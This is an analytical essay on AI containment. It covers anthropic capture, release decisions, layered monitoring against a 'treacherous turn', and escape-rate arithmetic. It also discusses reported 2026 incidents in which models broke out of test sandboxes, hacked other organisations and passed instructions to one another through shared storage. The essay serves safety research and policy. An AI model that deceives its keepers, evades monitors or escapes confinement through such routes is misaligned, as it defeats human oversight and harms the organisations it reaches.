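In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI that can never rule out that its world is a simulation, even after its release, may behave well everywhere in case someone is judging it. He called this "anthropic capture", and thought an imaginary simulator might restrain an AI better than a steel door. The idea applies best to a young superintelligence. An advanced civilisation could simulate many of these with few resources, so an AI in that position might suspect that it is simulated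 too.

Whether the AI behaves well depends on what it wants. Let *p* be the probability it gives to living in a simulation whose makers reward cooperation with humans. Write *R* for the value of that reward to the AI, *C* for what it would get by cooperating in the real world and *G* for what it would get by seizing control there. If a simulated AI that tries to seize control gets nothing, cooperation is the better choice when

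*p* × *R* > (1 − *p*) × (*G* − *C*).

Suppose the AI has a modest goal, such as keeping one computer running safely for a very long time. Controlling the whole world would achieve this completely (*G* = 1), while cooperating would achieve 90% of it, whether or not the AI is in a simulation (*R* = *C* = 0.9). The AI should then cooperate if *p* is above 10%. Now suppose the AI wants as much of something as possible, and seizing the real world would get it a billion times as much as the simulators would give it. It should then cooperate only if it is more than 99.9999999% sure that such simulators are judging it.

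The AI must also care about what happens inside a simulation. If it cares only about events in the real world, *R* is zero and no simulated reward can influence it. Such an AI might do as it liked whenever it suspected it was in a simulation.

The AI's beliefs about its simulators matter just as much. The simulators might want to see boldness instead of obedience, or care about something unconnected with humans, or nobody might be watching. An AI that agreed with Chalmers that most simulations run unobserved could think it was very probably in a simulation and still have little reason to impress anyone.

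The restraint could also disappear as the AI learns more. Yudkowsky's simulated humans are afraid of disturbing the computer that runs them, which keeps them from looking for bugs but doesn't stop them from deceiving its owners. An AI might avoid certain risks while it was unsure whether its world was real, then take them once it found good evidence that it was.

Anthropic capture would make premise 2 true whatever the AI's values, because an AI that couldn't tell the two worlds apart would behave the same way in both. Keepers who mistook this for benevolence might give the AI information or powers that revealed which world it was in, and so remove the uncertainty that was its only restraint.

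### Whether to release at all

Yampolskiy doesn't rely on such evidence, because he holds that keepers should never release a confined AI, even if they have reason to believe it is benign. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers wrote that he wasn't sure he agreed. He argued that someone will probably produce an unconfined AI+ sooner or later, and that it is presumably better if the first one is benign.

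A simple model shows how much the choice between releasing an AI+ and holding it back depends on the test. Suppose the first AI+ to get out settles the outcome for good. If the keepers hold theirs back, a rival may release one, which is as likely to be dangerous as benign. The keepers' own AI+ also had a 50% chance of being benign before it passed their test. Waiting ends badly only if a rival releases a dangerous AI+, so releasing theirs is better when the chance of a rival release is above the figure in the last column.

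| Share of dangerous AIs that would pass the test | Chance that the keepers' AI is benign | Release is better if the chance of a rival release exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 18% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% | 95% |
| 100% | 50% | no figure; at best the choices are equal |

Chalmers's argument works even if a rival release is fairly unlikely, provided the test is good. If the test is poor, the argument needs a rival release to be almost certain, and even then the keepers gain little by releasing their own AI first. The last row applies to an AI++ that can recognise any test and wants to get out. In that case, simulated worlds give the keepers no reason to prefer their own AI to a stranger's.

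Chalmers's reply also depends on the first benign AI+ making a lasting difference. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would prevent people from building others until they understood the risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same level, so more capable rivals would exist by the time it was ready. This objection also counts against his own argument about release, because years of testing in simulated worlds would delay a benign AI+, and competitors who skipped the tests could build an AI+ first.

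Yampolskiy's rule doesn't depend on the quality of the test, which is an advantage when the evidence is this weak, but it binds only those who accept it. If every laboratory followed the rule, the chance of a rival release would be close to zero, and waiting would be the better choice in every row of the table. A laboratory that follows it alone gives up its influence over which AI+ comes first.

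The dispute is therefore as much about what other developers will do as about AI. In 2010 Chalmers already expected that commercial, intellectual or military competition might lead developers to ignore constraints that slowed them down. OpenAI released Astra to the public although Apollo considered its own results weak evidence, but OpenAI also had other evidence, including the replayed coding tasks, and it monitors the model in use. If only one laboratory adopted Yampolskiy's rule now, it would be confining its AI while its competitors sold theirs with internet access, and the first unconfined AI+ might well come from a developer that had never tried to confine it.

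## Useless against superintelligence, useful early on

Although Chalmers expected competition to undermine containment, he still recommended it for the first systems. His position combines two claims:

1. An AI++ that wants to leave its simulated world almost certainly will.
2. With early AI and AI+, keepers who avoid red pills and communication can expect at least an initial period in which they observe the systems without giving them control over our world.

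The claim about AI++ rests on its presumed skill at persuading its keepers, and it applies only if the AI wants to get out. Chalmers made a modest claim about early systems, calling the expectation "not unreasonable" without estimating how long the period would last.

A period of observation is useful only if the lessons apply to the stronger systems that follow and the keepers notice when the period is ending. It would also do them little good if a competitor released a dangerous AI in the meantime.

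*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) agrees that containment is "not a long-term solution". Babcock and colleagues want to use it to test AI that learns what humans value and helps its makers find and fix its faults, or at least doesn't resist them. An AI with both properties wouldn't need a container, but experience with software suggests that developers won't get it right on the first try. On this view, containment gives developers more time to build such an AI, and if they fail, it has only postponed the problem. Babcock and colleagues are slightly more hopeful than Chalmers about containing superintelligence, because they think very narrow communication channels might stop even a superintelligent AI from tricking an operator.

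### One layer among several

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) treats containment as one part of a larger system modelled on the defences of a nuclear power station.

| Layer | In a nuclear power station | For an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | A reactor that tends not to run out of control | Goals and a structure that make the AI less dangerous |
| Monitoring | Detectors that trigger emergency rods | Monitors that stop the AI if it starts to improve itself or turn on its owners |
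| Isolation | A concrete shell | A sealed computer or a simulated world |
| Measures outside | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Ways to stop an AI that has escaped |

Turchin puts most of his hope in the monitoring. Bostrom calls the moment when an AI that has been cooperating begins to work against its owners the "treacherous turn". Turchin points out that an AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so anyone who can read its thinking should be able to see the decision. He concedes that this opportunity might last a millisecond. People monitoring an AI today would probably miss it, since Donnelly and colleagues couldn't reliably detect even a model's unspoken judgement that it was in a test.

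He expects little from isolation alone, giving it about a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent AI. If keepers ever need the box, he writes, they have most likely already failed. The comparison with a reactor fails at the outermost layer, he notes, because radioactive contamination thins out with distance and time, while an escaped AI gains resources.

Many weak measures could still add up to a strong defence. Turchin supposes that keepers use about 30 of them and that each fails 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 30 fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But if one flaw in the host computer lets an AI disable ten measures at once, the keepers effectively have far fewer than 30. A more capable AI would also defeat each measure more often, and if each fails 99.9% of the time, all 30 fail together 97% of the time. The same system could therefore hold an early AI and be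 nearly worthless against an AI++, which is roughly what Chalmers's two claims predict.

AI companies combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that one failure does less damage, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The report also describes tests in which skilled attackers given ten attempts got past the safeguards about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each had about a 7% chance of success. These attackers were trying to misuse a model, not help one escape, but a confined AI may also get more than one attempt.

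### Why a constant rate of escape misleads

Suppose a confined AI has the same chance *p* of escaping every week. The chance that it escapes at least once in *n* weeks is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*.

A weekly risk of 1% adds up to about 41% over a year, while a weekly risk of 0.01% adds up to about 0.5%. If keepers had a reliable estimate of the weekly risk, they could decide how long to run the experiment.

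Turchin reasons the same way about the number of times people use a powerful AI. If each question to an oracle has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, people can ask 1,000 questions and still have about a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. He therefore recommends using such an AI as rarely as possible. For example, people could ask it once for a simpler program that searches for drugs, instead of consulting it about every drug.

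A constant rate suits a component that breaks at random, but an AI's chance of escape depends on what it can do, and developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. If *p*₁ is the chance in the first week, *p*₂ in the second and so on, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *pₙ*).

The table compares a constant rate of 0.01% a week with one that starts there and doubles every four weeks.

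| Time since the start | Chance of an escape so far, constant rate | Chance of an escape so far, doubling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 weeks | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 24 weeks | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 36 weeks | 0.4% | 19% |
| 44 weeks | 0.4% | 57% |
| 52 weeks | 0.5% | 98% |

The doubling time is invented, but the example shows how little the keepers can learn from a good record. In either case, they would probably see no escape in the first 24 weeks. If they began by thinking the two cases equally likely, 24 weeks without an escape should lower their probability for the doubling rate only to 49%.

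Real rates needn't rise smoothly. They fall when keepers repair flaws, and they can jump when a model finds a flaw that no earlier model could find. That flaw added nothing to the risk before, but similar or stronger models may now find it almost every time. An average over the earlier models would then badly underestimate the rate for the next one.

Even a constant escape rate is hard to measure. If a laboratory runs an AI for a year without an escape, it can be 95% confident only that the weekly chance of escape is below about 5.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the chance is below 0.01% would take about 575 years without an escape. Keepers can't establish that a container is very safe just by observing that nothing has gone wrong yet.

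### Broken barriers and open ones

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had got out of a restricted environment during testing. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (The Canadian Press, 2026) lists similar disclosures from Meta, involving one company, and Google, involving three.

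These incidents are evidence about both the models' ability to break barriers and people's care in maintaining them. According to OpenAI, its models broke through a barrier meant to hold them. This is evidence of ability, and better models will probably be more able to do it. If testers leave a connection open, that is evidence about their care, because a much weaker model could use it.

Some of the failures in 2026 were clearly human. In an essay on the incidents, the cryptographer Matthew Green recounts that an OpenAI team saw suspicious activity in late May but did nothing, and the company acted only in early July, after the agents had crashed one of its services. It then rebuilt the environment without repairing a flaw that had been public for weeks. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning believe companies have often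 not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally.

Babcock and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2017. They worried that a container might be secure but so awkward to use that a researcher would eventually disable something essential to get around a limitation. They therefore wanted its designers to work with AI researchers and test it with the tools those researchers use.

Some models acted on real systems that they believed were simulated. Chalmers had worried about the opposite mistake, in which an AI believes its simulated world is real until it finds a clue that it isn't. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid, so training an AI in worlds where its actions harm no one could make it more dangerous if the barrier later fails. These cases don't show that the models would knowingly attack a real company, but their mistake didn't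 reduce the harm to the companies they attacked.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told Fortune that the rogue agents in these incidents came from leaky sandboxes (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). A sandbox is an environment that isolates a program from the rest of a computer or network. LeCun also has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

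LeCun's diagnosis fits the unrepaired flaw and the ignored warning very well, but it is less reassuring about barriers that fail despite normal maintenance. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the conclusion of a test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern AI agent with strong hacking skills. A virtual machine is software that imitates a separate computer, and companies routinely use it to isolate programs they don't trust. Babcock and colleagues examined the major virtual machine products and found that every one had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. These flaws are all engineering failures in LeCun's sense, but engineers have been repairing them for decades and new ones keep appearing.

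### Green's question about sandboxes

Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He thinks the known incidents may be only a small part of the total, because outside investigators keep finding traces of more agent activity on public websites. In a later incident, in September, OpenAI paused some training of its latest internal model after catching an agent communicating with an outside system.

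Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that changed each other's behavior by leaving instructions in a place they all shared (quoted in Willison, 2026). He compares this to a worm, a malicious program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another, and warns that instructions could spread the same way among personal assistants with access to people's messages and documents. OpenAI has found that models will pass on such instructions, but Green knew of no case outside research.

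Isolating each agent is therefore not enough if the agents share anything they can write to and read from. In Lampson's terms, the shared place is a storage channel. One shared folder can connect all 4,950 pairs among a hundred agents. Testing a single agent would miss the problem, because the agent might behave well until it reads a message from another.

LeCun would presumably propose building better sandboxes. That could mean giving each agent its own copy of everything, which is feasible for short tests but defeats the purpose of having a team of agents work on one project. Chalmers's plan avoids part of the difficulty by putting the barrier around the whole simulated society. Its inhabitants can exchange messages freely, and the keepers try to control only what crosses the barrier. But the keepers would have to understand a society instead of a single mind, and its members could plan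 together.

### When the early period might end

Chalmers tentatively suggested that the signal could be AI beginning to design systems as intelligent as itself. That may be close to happening outside any simulation. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which notes that some companies may be close to fully automating AI research. An AI could then build its successor without human involvement.

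Turchin preferred to limit the AI's capability. A reactor can run usefully at a steady level without exploding, and he thought an AI might also run usefully and safely at about the level of ten people working together. He considered anything above the level of a thousand people unsafe, because it could break most of the defences he listed. He admitted that ten was an intuitive bet, based on the number of people a boss typically manages. It is also unclear how to measure a model's capability in people, since it may match a large team at some tasks and a poor employee at others.

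This unevenness is a problem for Chalmers's scale as well. To break out of a sandbox, a model needs to be good at finding software flaws, but not at medicine or judging character. The early period may therefore be over for one kind of barrier while it continues for another. Keepers who wait to tighten an AI's confinement until it surpasses people at everything could be years late.

Recent tests of hacking ability show how quickly this can happen. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute had built for testing. In December the Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), which reports that both OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network without help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released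 only that summer, never succeeded. Going from no successes to success in every completed run, between one generation of models and the next, is much closer to a jump than to a constant weekly rate.

The Institute's report also lists limits of the result: the models ran with their safeguards off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Attacking a company's network also differs from escaping a container, though both require finding weaknesses that the designers missed.

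The evaluation group METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

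METR's judgement supports Chalmers's claim that there is an early period, since people could still use and study these models without much risk of catastrophe. But a risk that is low because of limited capability will rise as capability grows, unless something else improves in time. METR also wrote in the review that it wasn't confident its methods would detect a higher risk. Even an outside evaluator with special access might miss the change, so keepers may get no clear warning that the early period is over.

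### Which lessons carry over

Babcock and colleagues distinguish two ways AI might develop. In a "soft takeoff", capability grows gradually, and people can learn about it by experiment. In a "hard takeoff", it grows very quickly after some critical point, perhaps because the AI has become as good as its makers at improving AI. Lessons from weak systems are worth more in a soft takeoff. But Babcock and colleagues accept Yudkowsky's warning that even then, an AI may adopt new and unwelcome plans once it surpasses people, because those plans have become possible.

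Much of what developers learn about a container while it holds a weaker AI still applies to a stronger one. A stronger AI can't use a flaw that has already been repaired, and a proof that the container handles every possible input holds for any AI. But a stronger AI may find flaws that the weaker one never came near, so a container that held the weaker AI won't necessarily hold the stronger one. For this reason, Babcock and colleagues wanted containers to undergo years of independent review. They cite Schneier's law, which says that anyone can invent a security system that he himself cannot break.

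Lessons about an AI's motives are less reliable. If a weak AI cooperates because it has no prospect of taking control, the keepers can't infer from its good behaviour what it would do with a better chance, since a benign AI would behave the same way. They could watch it for years and learn mainly that it isn't yet able to take control.

Some harms would also take too long to appear. Turchin recalls the writer Stanisław Lem's example of an AI that changes the composition of toothpaste because it has calculated that this will gradually lower human fertility and so solve the world's ecological problems. Keepers who observed this AI for a year might see no harm. Monitors looking for a treacherous turn would also find nothing, because the AI isn't hiding a plot and may think it is doing what people asked.

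What laboratories learn about themselves probably carries over best to stronger models. A team that takes more than a month to act on a warning from a weak model has no reason to expect to do better with a strong one. OpenAI's lesson in May and July did little harm compared with what Chalmers feared, and staff can practice responding faster without knowing anything about an AI++. This is a more ordinary benefit than finding out whether a mind is benign, but it doesn't require the AI to reveal its true intentions.

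### Whether containment makes people reckless

Containment could leave people worse off if trusting it leads them to take greater risks. Turchin compares a container to a helmet that makes its wearer ride faster, and thinks a complex containment system might encourage its owners to run more dangerous experiments. He also points out that the Chernobyl disaster happened during a test that simulated an accident.

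Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a somewhat similar change. A year earlier, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but such access had since become routine. Anthropic says that better safeguards and training have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing. If the chance of a failure fell to a tenth and the possible damage grew a hundredfold, the expected damage would grow tenfold.

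This doesn't prove that false confidence is to blame. Anthropic's developers are more productive with the wider access, and the company argues that not using capable agents now means giving up more than it once did. People may reasonably accept more risk for a larger benefit. But the early period was supposed to be a time for observing AI before granting it access, and developers have spent much of it granting access instead. The objection is therefore stronger against containment as companies practise it than against what Chalmers proposed.

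### Rivals and the October letter

Containment takes money and time that a less careful competitor can spend on capability. Turchin estimated that a full system might need hundreds or thousands of people working for years, cost billions of dollars, and be obsolete as soon as a new type of AI appeared. He also noted that a well-confined AI can't stop other people's AIs, so effective containment gives an advantage to projects that care less about safety.

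Suppose five developers each have a 5% chance a year of letting a dangerous AI escape, and their chances are independent. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 23%. If one developer makes its own AI perfectly secure, the figure falls only to 19%. If all five reduce their risk to 1%, it falls to about 5%. A careful laboratory can help lower the other developers' risk by publishing what it learns, because competitors can then copy an easy fix or a better test, though they are less likely to copy a practice that delays their product by a year.

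The Center for AI Safety reports that "Pacing the Frontier" reaches a similar conclusion about slowing AI development. A company or country that slows down alone risks losing its lead, so competitors would have to slow down together, and each would need a way to verify that the others were slowing down too.

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for a collective approach to containment in an open letter (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). They wanted developers to isolate advanced models from external networks at first and submit to independent oversight. They also proposed an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had signed a voluntary safety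 accord at the White House a month earlier, but the scientists considered voluntary commitments insufficient.

According to The Canadian Press, the letter predicts that without immediate changes, future incidents will be "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure. In the short term, it recommends disconnecting models capable of cyberattacks from the internet. This resembles Chalmers's advice for the early stages, except that the scientists want physical disconnection rather than a simulated world. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who helped draft the letter, said the drafters had talked to people in both AI and computer security (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

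Disconnection would have prevented a model under test from reaching another company over the internet. But Babcock and colleagues pointed out that an AI on a disconnected machine could still tamper with the test results, the monitoring system or the hardware. A developer also can't keep an agent offline if it sells the agent to work on the internet, so the recommendation to disconnect applies mainly before release.

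Two prominent objections to the letter's approach came a few days before it. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, told Reuters the previous Friday that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI. LeCun, who didn't sign the letter, argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and not signs of an existential risk. But his diagnosis is compatible with most of the letter's demands. If sandboxes leak because companies build and maintain them badly, standards and inspections are a normal remedy, as they are for boilers and aircraft, whether or not AI could ever threaten humanity.

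Virkkunen's objection is more direct, since it implies that no new body is needed, at least in Europe. However, the scientists wanted an international body, and a European law can't by itself set rules for every laboratory in the world. Riehl noted that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested a similar body, an international "technology stability board" that would regulate the testing and release of models and include incident reporting.

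The register may be the most useful part of the proposal for judging how long the early period will last. One laboratory's year without an escape is weak evidence, but if 20 similar laboratories all reported honestly and had no escapes for a year, they could be 95% confident that each one's weekly chance of an escape was below about 0.3%. They would learn even more from failures and near misses, because these would show which barriers the newest models could break and which ones people had left open. The 0.3% figure would apply only to the models they had tested, so they would have to start counting again with each substantially more capable generation.
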